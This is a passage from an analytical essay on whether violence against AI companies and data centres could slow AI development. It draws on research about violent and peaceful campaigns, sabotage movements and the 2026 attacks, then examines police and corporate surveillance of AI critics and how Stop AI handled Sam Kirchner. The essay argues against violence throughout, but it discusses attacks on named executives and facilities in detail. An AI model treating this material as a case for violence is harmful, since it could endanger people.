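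A philosopher could remove these objections by stipulating that one killing would definitely prevent extinction and that nothing else would. People who reject violence would disagree about this case. Mowshowitz writes that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective", and he allows no exceptions. Many others would accept the killing, just as they would sacrifice one person to save five from a train. Yudkowsky replied in 2008 that human beings are never in a position to know such things, though he admitted that this felt like a dodge. His reply does dodge the question about the imaginary case, but it is a good answer to a real person who claims to be in that position, since that person would have to know how rival companies, governments and the public would all react to a murder.

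People who reject violence only because they expect it to fail should probably be a little less confident than the public debate suggests. One reader of *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* pointed out that people who support terrorism are unlikely to come forward and correct the author's mistakes. The author replied that an AI model had suggested setting out the best case for violence, and that he had decided not to because someone might quote it out of context. His caution is understandable, but it means that few people have tested the practical arguments against a determined opponent. The objections that violence endangers bystanders and lets one person decide for everyone don't depend on whether it would work.

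## Would violence slow AI down?

An attack could slow AI by destroying something developers need, though the effect would depend on how easily they could replace it. An attack could also slow AI by changing what voters and governments do about developers. That depends on how people react to political violence, which researchers have studied in many other disputes.

### What an attack would have to change

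AI companies need skilled staff, computers, money and knowledge. To slow the whole field, an attacker would have to take away something the victim couldn't soon replace and no rival could supply.

Losing a chief executive probably wouldn't slow AI down. OpenAI's board gave some idea of what would happen when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Within days, Microsoft had offered jobs to him and his colleagues, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave. The board took him back after five days. If it hadn't, many of them would have continued their work at a richer company. Altman's death would be a greater loss than his dismissal because he couldn't lead his colleagues elsewhere, but they would still have their skills and plenty of companies willing to hire them.

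Leading researchers are harder to replace, but OpenAI kept releasing stronger models after losing several of them. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, both left in 2024 and later founded AI companies. The economist Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less, but outsiders published about 8% more, and some of the outsiders' work was unusually influential. So a researcher's death could badly hurt a company without slowing the field.

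Wrecking a data centre would destroy expensive chips and perhaps set its owner back by months. But large developers spread their computing over many sites and keep copies of their models, and their rivals would have no reason to stop. Knowledge is even harder to destroy, because researchers have published much of what they know and anyone can download the models that some companies release. Attacks also lead companies to hire guards and restrict access, which costs them little compared with what they spend on computing. The restrictions may hurt critics more, because journalists and inspectors find it harder to learn what a closed company is doing.

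Even governments have struggled to stop a technology this way. Most analysts hold Israel responsible for killing several Iranian nuclear scientists from 2010 onwards, including Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020. Within days of his death, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the country to enrich uranium to 20%, and by April 2021 Iran was enriching it to 60%, close to the level needed for a bomb. Iran might have done this anyway, since the United States had already abandoned the 2015 nuclear agreement, and sabotage of Iran's equipment probably delayed its programme somewhat. But someone acting alone against AI would lack a state's resources and would face developers in the United States, China and elsewhere, rather than one programme in one country.

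### Violent and peaceful campaigns against governments

An attack would be unlikely to do enough damage by itself to slow AI down, so it would have to work mainly through politics. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, nearly all of which aimed to bring down a regime, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. They counted a campaign as a success only if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had visibly contributed to the result. Of the mainly non-violent campaigns, 53% succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

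Their explanation is that more people will join a peaceful movement, and that a government loses support when it attacks peaceful people. They also expected non-violent campaigns to be better at persuading soldiers and police to change sides, but found no significant difference.

The comparison may also overstate how well peaceful campaigns work. Stephan and Chenoweth admit that their data may miss peaceful movements that governments crushed at the start. They took most of their violent campaigns from a database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and people who fight such wars may have chosen violence because they faced unusually brutal opponents. Some campaigns they counted as non-violent had violent members. The sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley later found that riots often accompanied moves towards democracy. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of non-violent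 revolutions had succeeded since 2010, although the success rate of violent ones had dropped to 8%.

These results carry over to AI only loosely. The data leave out social and economic campaigns such as the American civil rights movement, which resembles a campaign for AI regulation more than a war of independence does. A mass uprising can also paralyse a country because its rulers need soldiers, officials and workers to obey, whereas AI companies need far fewer people to cooperate. The point about participation is the most relevant, since a movement for a treaty needs many supporters in several countries, and a firebombing gives most people a reason to stay away.

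Abrahms (2006) studied a closer parallel to the April attacks: the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. The groups had achieved three of their 42 policy aims, or 7%. Middle East Forum identifies these successes as Hezbollah twice driving foreign troops out of Lebanon and the Tamil Tigers winning control of parts of Sri Lanka. (The Sri Lankan army destroyed the Tigers in 2009.) Groups that attacked civilians more often than military targets consistently failed.

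Abrahms attributes the failures to people inferring an opponent's aims from his actions. If a group kills civilians, the public concludes that the group wants to destroy their society and that concessions would be pointless. Similarly, people who see a photograph of a burnt gate may decide that the attacker hated Altman, or hated technology, and never consider his argument about extinction from AI.

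Abrahms's figure is probably too low, though. Every group in his sample was still active after 2001, so he would have missed any that had won earlier and disbanded. The political scientist Robert Pape counted policy changes after about half of the suicide bombing campaigns he studied. Abrahms replied that ten of Pape's eleven campaigns were against the same three countries, and that Pape had treated partial withdrawals as victories. Abrahms (2012) says expert opinion has swung from one side to the other and back.

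He also left out publicity, which he agrees that terrorists often win. The UN General Assembly invited Yasser Arafat to speak in 1974, two years after Palestinian gunmen killed eleven Israelis at the Munich Olympics. But publicity would help someone who fears AI less, because most Americans already think AI could destroy humanity. A lone attacker also has nothing to bargain with, because nobody can promise that strangers who fear the same technology will stop. The groups in Abrahms's sample had existed since 1978 on average, and could at least offer to stop their own attacks if a government gave in.

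### How white voters reacted to riots in the 1960s

Unlike these two studies, *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) is about voters in a democracy. It examined how black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 affected news coverage and elections. In counties near non-violent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5%.

Riots are harder to study, because places that had them may have differed from other places in ways that also affected votes. Wasow got round this by comparing counties that were wet and dry in the week after Martin Luther King's murder, when most of the riots of April 1968 happened. Rain kept people off the streets that week, but it shouldn't otherwise have changed anyone's vote in November. He estimated that the riots moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5% to 7.9%. Rain later that month, when there were few protests,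 had no such link with the vote, so the result is unlikely to come from other differences between wet and dry counties.

Wasow then simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times as if 137 violent protests had not happened. Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat, beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the simulations. This shows how close the election was, but the simulations assume that his estimate of the riots' effect is right, so they aren't separate evidence for it.

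He also found that violence by protesters led to more and longer articles, placed closer to the front page, even after he accounted for violence by the police. But reports of peaceful protests were more likely to mention civil rights, while reports of violent ones concentrated on police and shooting. In mid-1963, after a wave of peaceful protest, 48% of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem. By August 1967, after several summers of riots, about 41% named crime and disorder. An attacker who wants attention will probably get it, but people may focus on the violence instead of the attacker's cause.

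Wasow cites research that points the other way. Ryan Enos and two colleagues found that the 1992 Los Angeles riot brought some voters to the polls and increased support for certain education measures. Others found that welfare spending rose after riots. A week after King's murder, Congress passed a major fair housing law that also included new penalties for rioting. So officials may make concessions after violence even while voters turn against the people responsible.

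Enos told Stanford Social Innovation Review that the 1960s are an uncertain guide to the present, because racial politics have changed and the riots then were far more destructive than recent ones. They are an even weaker guide to the effects of a single firebombing. A riot involves thousands of people with a grievance that others can see, and in 1968 one party was campaigning on law and order. People in both parties worry about AI, and the fire at Altman's home damaged a gate. The attack probably changed very few votes in either direction.

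### The radical flank effect

Violence might still help a cause by making its peaceful supporters look reasonable. The radical flank effect is how a movement's most extreme members change support for its moderates. It can be positive, if people compare the two groups and prefer the moderates, or negative, if people blame the moderates for what the extremists do.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the first, some participants read about an animal rights group that held peaceful marches and teach-ins. Others read that the group blocked traffic and threw animal blood over delivery trucks, and that some of its members advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. The second experiment repeated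 the test with climate groups.

In both experiments, people supported the moderate group more if the other group had used radical tactics. The gain was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers varied). In the animal rights experiment, support for the radical group fell about four times as much as support for the moderate group rose. Radical aims alone had little effect. If the same is true of AI, Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban does little to make PauseAI look moderate.

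Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports the effect. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same Britons before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022, and found that support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53%. The sociologist Herbert Haines found that moderate civil rights groups received much more money from outside donors in the late 1960s, when riots and the Black Power movement made them look like the safer choice. Wasow finds that white voters moved towards Nixon in the same years, so a radical flank can apparently bring moderates more money and still cause their side to lose an election.

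The attack on Altman's home was unlikely to have a positive effect. Participants in the experiments read about two separate organisations in succession, which Simpson and colleagues say may have encouraged them to notice the contrast. They also warn that a movement's opponents may deliberately tie the moderates to the radicals, and this happened within days of the firebombing. The accused man did not belong to a separate, named radical group, news reports linked him to PauseAI's chat server, and Sriram Krishnan blamed "the doomers" in general. In addition, no one in the experiments' radical groups had tried to kill anybody. Just Stop Oil annoyed drivers, and people may react quite differently to a firebomb at a family's house.

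### Malm's case for sabotage

Andreas Malm, a Swedish academic, argued for destroying property in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), though he opposes attacks on people. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* cites the book as an example of escalating rhetoric. Malm points out that the climate movement stayed peaceful for decades while companies kept building power stations and pipelines. He argues that movements now famous for peaceful protest also had members who destroyed property. In his view, sabotage would make fossil fuel projects a riskier investment and press governments to ban them, and a radical flank would help the moderates negotiate.

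He is right that popular history leaves out a lot of damage. British suffragettes smashed windows and burnt empty buildings. But they stopped when the First World War began in 1914, and Parliament didn't give any women the vote in national elections until 1918, so historians still disagree about whether the fires helped.

In one of Malm's recent examples, Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya damaged the Dakota Access oil pipeline and its construction equipment in 2016 and 2017, but oil began flowing in 2017. Courts later sentenced Reznicek to eight years in prison and Montoya to six. A judge lengthened Reznicek's sentence by applying a terrorism provision.

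Genetically modified crops are a better example for him. In July 1999 Peter Melchett, who ran Greenpeace in Britain, and 27 others tore up part of a field of modified maize in Norfolk. A jury acquitted them of criminal damage. Around the same time, supermarkets dropped modified ingredients and European governments stopped approving new crops until 2004. Destroying test fields may have contributed, though shoppers' distrust probably mattered more. Melchett's group also acted openly and waited for the police, which is much closer to civil disobedience than to an attack at four in the morning. The technology also kept spreading elsewhere, and the area planted with modified crops worldwide grew from about 40 million hectares in 1999 to more than 190 million in 2018.

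The main difficulty with applying Malm's argument to AI is that stopping one AI developer doesn't protect anyone from extinction. Stopping one pipeline, or the coal power station in Yudkowsky's comparison, does some good. Investors would also be hard to frighten, since they already risk losing everything to a competitor, and the cost of more guards is unlikely to change their minds.

### The Animal and Earth Liberation Fronts

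The Animal Liberation Front (ALF) and the Earth Liberation Front (ELF) are the closest precedent for a campaign of sabotage against AI. Both were loose networks without formal membership, and both attacked research laboratories and businesses. According to HSToday, they committed more than 189 acts of vandalism and arson over three decades, with no deaths, and caused nearly $43 million in damage over one six-year period.

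The most expensive of these attacks did $12 million of damage in 1998 to a ski resort at Vail, Colorado, that planned to expand into a forest. The resort rebuilt and opened the expansion in 2000. In 2001 ELF members burnt a horticulture centre at the University of Washington because they believed a scientist there was genetically engineering poplar trees. The fire destroyed his colleagues' work on endangered plants, and the university put up a new building.

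Threats against individuals had more effect. Dario Ringach, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave up his experiments on monkeys in 2006 after activists harassed his family and someone left a firebomb meant for a colleague at the wrong house. His case is evidence that fear can stop a person's work. But the threats did not stop the field, and they eventually led to organised resistance. David Jentsch, another scientist at the university, helped organise a public rally in support of animal research after activists burnt his car in 2009.

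In Britain, campaigners against the animal-testing company Huntingdon Life Sciences used threats and arson alongside lawful protest, and many of its business partners dropped it. The government arranged for the Bank of England to give Huntingdon an account, and the company survived. Courts sent the campaign's leaders to prison. Across Britain, scientists carried out about 2.7 million procedures on animals in 2000 and about 3.7 million in 2010. The attacks didn't prevent this increase, much of which came from breeding genetically modified mice.

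The American networks shrank after an FBI investigation called Operation Backfire. Ten people pleaded guilty in Oregon and received prison sentences of roughly three to thirteen years in 2007. Lawful campaigners suffered as well. In 2006 Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, which increased the penalties for interfering with businesses that use animals. The act exempts peaceful protest, but civil liberties groups argued that its wording would scare off peaceful protesters anyway. In 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general criticised the FBI for investigating members of groups such as Greenpeace on weak grounds. The arsonists were only partly responsible for this treatment, since the terrorist attacks of September 2001 had made the authorities much more aggressive in general. But the arsonists gave officials a reason to use the word "terrorism" about causes that most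 people pursued peacefully.

AI companies are better protected against this kind of campaign than universities were. When a biologist gives up animal research, few employers compete to hire her, and her university may be glad to avoid further trouble. AI companies compete fiercely for staff and can pay for their security.

### Did killing Brian Thompson change the insurers?

People who think violence works often point to health insurance, and they have more evidence than Anthem's decision to drop an anaesthesia policy the day after the shooting. In June 2025 dozens of American insurers promised to require advance approval for fewer treatments and to answer requests faster. At the announcement, Mehmet Oz, who runs Medicare, spoke of violence in the streets over the issue. A month earlier, a shareholder had sued UnitedHealth, claiming it had concealed how much the backlash after the killing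 would keep it from using the aggressive methods its profit forecasts relied on.

These facts make it plausible that the killing added to the pressure. But insurers had signed a similar promise in 2018, UnitedHealthcare had announced in 2023 that it would remove about a fifth of its approval requirements, and a January 2024 federal rule already required many plans to decide faster from 2026. The shareholder's claim is an accusation by someone seeking compensation for losses, while UnitedHealth attributed its poor results to patients using more care than it expected. The insurers' promise was also voluntary, so it may achieve as little as the 2018 one did.

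Even if the killing helped change how insurers behave, the case is a poor guide to AI. Mangione's supporters wanted changes that each insurer could make on its own. An insurer can quickly approve more scans and stay in business, even if its shareholders are a little unhappy. Most campaigners who fear extinction from AI want all the leading developers to stop or slow down together, which one frightened chief executive can't bring about.

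### What peaceful opponents have achieved

Residents who object to data centres have had far more visible success than anyone who has attacked one. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. That is roughly the total for all of 2025. State legislators filed more than 300 bills about data centres in the first six weeks of the year and proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of passing one.

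Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same period. Members mostly worry about water, air quality and cost. One resident complained that households, not the developer, would pay for improvements to the local utility. These groups have used petitions, council meetings and elections, and many councils have the power to give them what they want.

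The count should be treated with some caution because Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, a consulting firm that sells advice about political risk to data centre projects and so has a reason to make the risk look large. The count also combines delays with cancellations, and a delay may last only a few months. S&P Global reports that many projects are still going ahead. A company that loses one site can often build at another, which would also limit the effect of an attack.

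Still, even a fraction of $130 billion is far more than saboteurs have managed. A moratorium would also apply to every company in the state, whereas a fire affects one. This undermines the claim that lawful opposition to the AI industry achieves nothing, but it doesn't prove that peaceful methods will win a treaty on superintelligence, which is much harder than winning a zoning dispute.

### After the April attacks

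The surge in opposition to data centres came before the attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco, so the attacks can't have caused it. Their later effect is harder to judge. Mowshowitz wrote that "nothing hurts your cause more" than violence. One of his readers replied that nearly everything in the world, including the state, "was founded upon violence". The reader has a point about revolutions, in which armed movements seize a government and then make the laws, but nobody has suggested how a firebomber could gain similar control over an industry spread across several countries.

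But Mowshowitz's claim looks too strong for these two attacks. By September 2026 most Americans believed that AI could destroy humanity, and the heads of the leading companies were talking about slowing down, so the firebombing hadn't discredited the subject. This doesn't show that the firebombing helped, because a rise in concern between spring and autumn could have come from new AI models, job losses or warnings from people inside the industry. To measure its effect on opinion, researchers would need to have asked the same people the same questions shortly before and after 10 April, as Ostarek's team did in Britain.

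The timing of the policy changes also counts against the idea that the firebomb caused them. Altman responded to the attack by asking critics to calm down. He backed a slower pace only five months later, after Amodei had called for one. OpenAI published its call for mandatory safety rules the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning.

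## How have police and AI companies responded to the threat?

American police were watching people who oppose AI before the attacks of April 2026. In December 2025, an intelligence centre inside the Philadelphia Police Department warned other agencies that "domestic violent extremists" were probably interested in attacking AI data centres. *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) reports that the centre admitted in the same alert that it had no specific information about plans for an attack in its area.

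The centre's evidence consisted of social media posts, including one by a user who wanted to "burn down" data centres, a Facebook meme, and references to an anti-robot movement in the science fiction novel *Dune*. The centre also listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk, although the First Amendment protects speech and peaceful protest.

The police expected anger about data centres to turn violent, and four months later, in April, someone shot at the home of a councilman who had backed a data centre. But it is much easier to predict that an attack will happen somewhere than to identify the attacker beforehand, and a list of memes doesn't help the police identify anyone.

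### What "anti-tech extremism" covers

The Philadelphia centre is one of about 80 fusion centres, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. In May 2026 WIRED published *US Law Enforcement Warns of 'Anti-Tech Extremism' as AI Hatred Grows*. WIRED had obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from fusion centres, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, according to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into*.

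One report from New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau used the term "anti-tech violent extremism". Attack of the Fanboy's *US law enforcement has one domestic target in sight* notes that the term doesn't appear in any public FBI or Homeland Security guide. The bureau expected AI to cause large protests and unrest in cities such as New York over the next five years. It was also watching for people whose views about AI it considered paranoid, and it named followers of Ziz LaSota as a possible inspiration. Nobody has shown that the Zizian killings were connected to AI.

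Fusion centres also monitored protests against data centres and the "Tesla Takedown" rallies, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Over 1,000 leaked government pages show the FBI and DHS have a new domestic target*. Peaceful critics should not fall into a category labelled "violent". The Tesla rallies opposed Elon Musk's role in the government, so it is hard to see why they belong in a category about technology at all.

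The Northern Virginia Regional Intelligence Center listed photography, observation and implied threats as suspicious activities. Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026) points out that someone could attract attention just by taking pictures of a data centre. Police have good reason to ask questions about an implied threat, but taking a photograph from a public road is lawful, and the photographer is far more likely to be a reporter or an annoyed neighbour than a saboteur.

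Some of the other material was more serious. SITE Intelligence, a private company that monitors extremists, sent fusion centres bulletins about a "neo-Luddite" Discord server where a user had reportedly called for violence against technology executives and power plants. Police should know about such a post, but they can infer very little from it about the other people on the server.

The political setting makes critics more suspicious of the label. A presidential memorandum tells the Justice Department to focus on people with "anti-American", "anti-Christian" or "anti-capitalism" beliefs, and the same administration strongly supports building data centres. Hedges (2026), in *How the Trump Admin. Is Expanding the Definition of ‘Terrorism’*, interviews Daniel Boguslaw, a journalist who has studied the unpublished reports, and argues that the security agencies need to manufacture new kinds of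 threat to sustain themselves. This argument goes too far for AI, since somebody did shoot at a councilman's house, but a threat from a few people doesn't explain why police were monitoring rallies.

### Guards, badges and watch lists

AI companies have more immediate worries than the police, because some of the threats are against their own staff. After the reported threat against OpenAI in November 2025, the company told employees to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with its logo. These precautions make it harder for a stranger to pick out an employee on the street, without burdening anyone outside the company.

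Guards often have to decide quickly what kind of person they are dealing with. On 15 April 2026, five days after the firebombing, a man followed an employee through a door into Anthropic's lobby. He showed a guard an envelope with a senior executive's name on it and said the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The Currency's *The AI backlash has tech executives fearing for their lives*, which reprints the start of a Wall Street Journal report, says nobody was hurt. The guard had to stop the man whether he was threatening the executive, trying to help, or delusional.

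In September, security guards at OpenAI and Anthropic authorised a strike over pay. A union leader asked who could live in San Francisco on $22 an hour. Anthropic advised its employees to work from home.

Anthropic also tries to detect threats before they reach its offices. Krištopaitytė (2026) reported this for Cybernews in September 2026, in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, a day after Boguslaw published the original investigation in the American Prospect, a political magazine. His main evidence was a job advertisement and a podcast that two of Anthropic's security managers had recorded with the head of Samdesk, a company that sells alerts about breaking events.

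On the podcast, Keon Ellison, one of the managers, described an executive's visit to a large city where activists were planning a protest. Samdesk gave Anthropic about an hour's warning that the organisers had moved the protest forward, and Anthropic's security team brought the executive into the hotel through a service entrance. The job advertisement was for an analyst to investigate threats "including geopolitical instability, terrorism, crime, activism" and foreign governments' interest in AI companies. The salary was $180,000 to $230,000.

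Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach. Anthropic doesn't use that term, though one of its managers said on the podcast that he wanted security work to become "predictive and preventative". Anthropic did not answer Boguslaw's questions, but in July it told The Wall Street Journal that it uses a "person-of-interest process" to follow worrying behaviour and notice early if it is getting worse. The Journal said Anthropic's security staff had already been tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company reported to the police.

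Taking an executive around a protest does the protesters no harm beyond letting him avoid hearing them. Keeping track of someone who repeatedly behaves in a threatening way is ordinary security work. Listing activism beside terrorism is worse, because it encourages analysts to treat campaigning itself as a danger. Boguslaw's evidence neither shows nor rules out that Anthropic keeps files on peaceful activists. Anthropic could settle the matter by saying what gets a person onto its list and how they get off it.

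### The man who threatened Amodei in a chat

Anthropic also learns about threats from its own product. Clubic's *Anthropic surveille-t-elle les militants anti-IA avec un système de « précrime » ?* reports that on 14 August a man told Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in his sights. Anthropic told the San Francisco police five days later. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* places the same report to police in the previous year. An Anthropic employee refused to give officers the full messages, citing company policy. The police didn't arrest the man, who later said he had been joking.

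Boguslaw objects that Anthropic reported a user for speech and then withheld the evidence. The objection to the report is weak, because the user named a victim and claimed to have a weapon. If he had meant it and Anthropic had kept quiet, hardly anyone would have forgiven the company. The objection to withholding his messages is much stronger. Doing so protected neither Amodei nor the user, because officers can't judge whether a remark is a joke without reading what came before it.

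Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for Anthropic, since a company that fails to report a threat may be liable if the user carries it out. He also expects AI companies to report more people as public hatred of the companies grows, including people the companies know the police shouldn't pursue. A needless report does the company little harm, but it may lead armed officers to visit the person reported.

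### Judging what people do

To find dangerous people, police and companies can watch everyone who hates AI or expects it to kill them, or they can look at how people behave, an approach specialists call threat assessment. The Counter Extremism Project recommends that analysts look for a specific target, reconnaissance, capability and movement toward action, and says opposition to AI isn't enough.

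A specific target means a particular person or building rather than "the tech industry". Reconnaissance means finding out about the target's routines or defences. Capability means having the weapons, skills or access needed for an attack. Movement toward action covers steps such as travelling to the place or saying goodbye to relatives. Any one of these can be innocent. People photograph buildings, own guns and fly to San Francisco for many reasons, so an assessor asks whether the signs fit together and whether they are getting worse.

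This approach owes a lot to a US Secret Service study from the 1990s of 83 people who had attacked, or come close to attacking, prominent Americans. Fewer than a tenth had sent a direct threat to the target or to the police beforehand, though many had told someone else what they were thinking. So assessors can't just wait for threats, and someone who makes a threat may not be dangerous. Assessors usually then talk to the person and to people who know them. If the problem is a mental health crisis, treatment may prevent more harm than an arrest.

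The case against Daniel Moreno-Gama shows that threat assessment works only if someone notices the warning signs and passes them on. If the prosecution is right, he had chosen a victim, written down names and addresses, travelled from Texas and obtained a firebomb. Together these would have alarmed any competent assessor, whatever Moreno-Gama believed about AI. But police found his document only when they arrested him, and the clues that other people could see earlier, in his forum posts and on a podcast, were much vaguer.

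### Nine attackers among ten thousand people

Police could monitor more people in the hope of missing fewer attackers. As an invented example, suppose a country has 1,000,000 strong critics of AI, 10 of whom would attack someone. A police computer program scans everyone's posts. It flags 90% of the future attackers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else, which would be remarkably good.

The program flags 9 of the 10 attackers and misses one. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990 people, which is about 10,000. Police then have a list of roughly 10,009 names, and more than 99.9% of them belong to people who would never have hurt anyone. Spending ten hours on each name would take about 50 full-time investigators a year.

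The program is accurate, but attackers are so rare that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones. Even if it were improved to wrongly flag only 0.1% of harmless people, the list would still include about 1,000 of them alongside the 9 attackers. For half the people on the list to be attackers, the program could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless person in 111,000.

Suppose instead that police assess only people whose behaviour has worried someone, such as a relative or a forum moderator, and that these 1,000 people include 5 of the 10 future attackers. An assessment with the original error rates would flag 4 or 5 attackers and about 10 harmless people. Nearly a third of those flagged would be future attackers, and officers could investigate each person properly. But police would never examine the 5 attackers whom nobody reported. Someone who cares only about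 catching attackers might therefore prefer the longer list, but only if police could investigate 10,009 people well enough to find the 9 attackers among them.

They probably couldn't, because a quick look at someone's posts would mostly turn up more angry posts like the ones that put the person on the list. Real programs would also do worse than this imaginary one, because so few people have attacked anyone over AI that there is hardly any data to train or test a program on.

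### The case for watching more closely

Some monitoring of public anger is still useful. The Soufan Center, a security research group, says in *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) that a small but growing number of online comments about AI are violent, and that some of the most threatening concern local decisions about data centres. It had warned about such language in November 2025, before either of the April attacks. It also relays Veilleux-Lepage's worry that as executives get better protection, attackers will turn to local officials, who usually have none.

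A council can act on a warning like that without a list of suspects, by advising members on home security, taking threats against them seriously and putting an officer at a heated meeting. Counting threats made in public is very different from opening a file on each person who dislikes a data centre, even if the analysts read some of the same posts.

Police also have a fair argument for looking beyond known extremist groups. Counterterrorism agencies are used to tracing organisations, money and ideologies, and someone who attacks a data centre may have no connection to any of these. But if an attacker could hold almost any opinion, opinions are an especially bad way to find him, and police have more reason to look at behaviour.

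### Could treating critics as a threat make things worse?

Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, called the concerns in that city's alert "legitimate, popular political concerns". Spencer Reynolds of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, told WIRED that suspicious activity reports are "incredibly unreliable" and often describe vague or innocent behaviour. Pennsylvania's governor apologised for similar monitoring in 2010, after the state's homeland security office had paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of fracking.

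A police file can do harm even if it never leads to an arrest. A teacher or an immigrant who hears that officers monitor data centre protests may stay at home. Those who still come will tend to have less to lose, which hurts the protest without helping the police.

Mauro Lubrano, whose research on anti-technology extremism helped create the category, shares this concern. Fusion centres had shared an invitation to one of his lectures. He told WIRED that violence against technology is unacceptable but "should not be used as an excuse to securitize AI", by which he meant treating debate about AI as a security matter and silencing critics. He never meant the category to include people who speak at planning meetings, but he can't control how fusion centre analysts use it.

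Abrams argues that a response based purely on national security would make the problem worse. She wants police to look only for signs of violent intent, while politicians deal with the public's complaints about AI. She cites polls in which only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, and only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how to develop it. People who already feel ignored may see surveillance as proof that nobody will listen to them. The Counter Extremism Project also warns that surveillance could push some people towards violence.

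This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it has happened with AI, and the general evidence that political distrust leads to violence is mixed. The objection that granting limits on data centres after an attack rewards the attacker is weak, because residents were asking for those limits long before the shooting, and refusing them now would let one gunman determine the outcome for everyone else.

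The case for a narrow search holds even if Abrams is wrong and screening people for their opinions makes nobody angrier. Such screening would still overwhelm investigators with false alarms. It could also deprive them of their best source of information, since the people most likely to notice that an AI pessimist has become dangerous are often other AI pessimists. When Sam Kirchner disappeared, a critic of the AI companies phoned them to warn their security teams. People will be slower to make such calls if they expect to be flagged themselves.

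## How has the AI safety movement distanced itself, and has it done enough?

Members of Stop AI phoned the AI companies about Kirchner, although he had co-founded their group. People who ask a movement to distance itself from violence rarely mean anything this practical. They may want a group to condemn an attack or to deny any connection with the attacker, though such a denial can be wrong. A group can also exclude people who advocate violence, and it can try to prevent violence by talking someone down, giving frightened people something else to do, or calling the police.

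Condemnation and denial are the easiest responses to give, but journalists ask for them in the hours after an attack, when it is too late to protect the victim. Kirchner's colleagues had to exclude him and warn others about him before anyone knew whether he would attack an AI company.

### Stop AI and Sam Kirchner

Kirchner was 27, a former electrical engineering technician who had moved from Seattle to start Stop AI. Most of its members had once lived together in a house in West Oakland, according to KQED. He had repeatedly promised in public to stay non-violent, and friends told The Atlantic that they had believed him. They also described him as hot-headed and dogmatic, and thought his belief that AI would soon kill everyone was making him suffer. He often talked about AI killing his sister.

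On Sunday 16 November 2025, Kirchner argued with other members about the wording of messages for a demonstration and walked out of the meeting. That evening he allegedly demanded access to the group's money from Matthew Hall, whom members had elected leader less than three weeks earlier. Hall says he refused because he was worried about what Kirchner would do with the money, and that Kirchner then punched him several times in the head. Hall went to hospital and later showed The Atlantic his discharge form. He says Kirchner was apologetic the next morning but frustrated that the movement was so slow, and told him, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me."

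Members called the San Francisco police that Monday, but nothing came of it. They dealt with the matter privately for the next few days. Kirchner accepted responsibility, agreed to publicly admit what he had done, and stayed in touch until Thursday evening. Just before 4 a.m. on Friday, he posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He then missed a court hearing over his February arrest at OpenAI's offices. Members went to his home, found it unlocked and empty, and called the police again. They also warned the major AI companies and published a statement that named him, described the assault and asked him to get in touch.

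It is still unclear how serious the threat was. Callers reportedly told police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at OpenAI, and WIRED described a police recording that included an allegation that he might have bought weapons. But Stop AI wrote that it knew of no specific threat, and that its members had not believed he had a weapon or any means of getting one. The accounts may differ because a colleague's fear of what Kirchner might do turned into a report of something he had said as it passed from person to person. The warning was still justified, because his colleagues couldn't find him and had good reason to worry.

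Kirchner had taken his bicycle and left his phone and laptop behind. Two people who knew him guessed that he was camping. In July 2026, Omni reported that nobody knew where he was. No one has linked him to any attack since he disappeared.

Stop AI did the most important things right, since it protected its money, expelled Kirchner and warned the people who might be in danger. Its weakest decision was to wait from Monday to Friday before warning the companies. By Monday, Kirchner's colleagues believed that he had beaten someone, wanted money for an unknown purpose and had given up non-violence. That seems enough to justify a call to OpenAI, whose doors he had already blocked. In their defence, he seemed sorry, and telling the company might have ended the contact that let them see how he was doing. An adviser to Stop AI later wrote of feeling "responsible for not having picked up on" the possibility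 that he would go so far.

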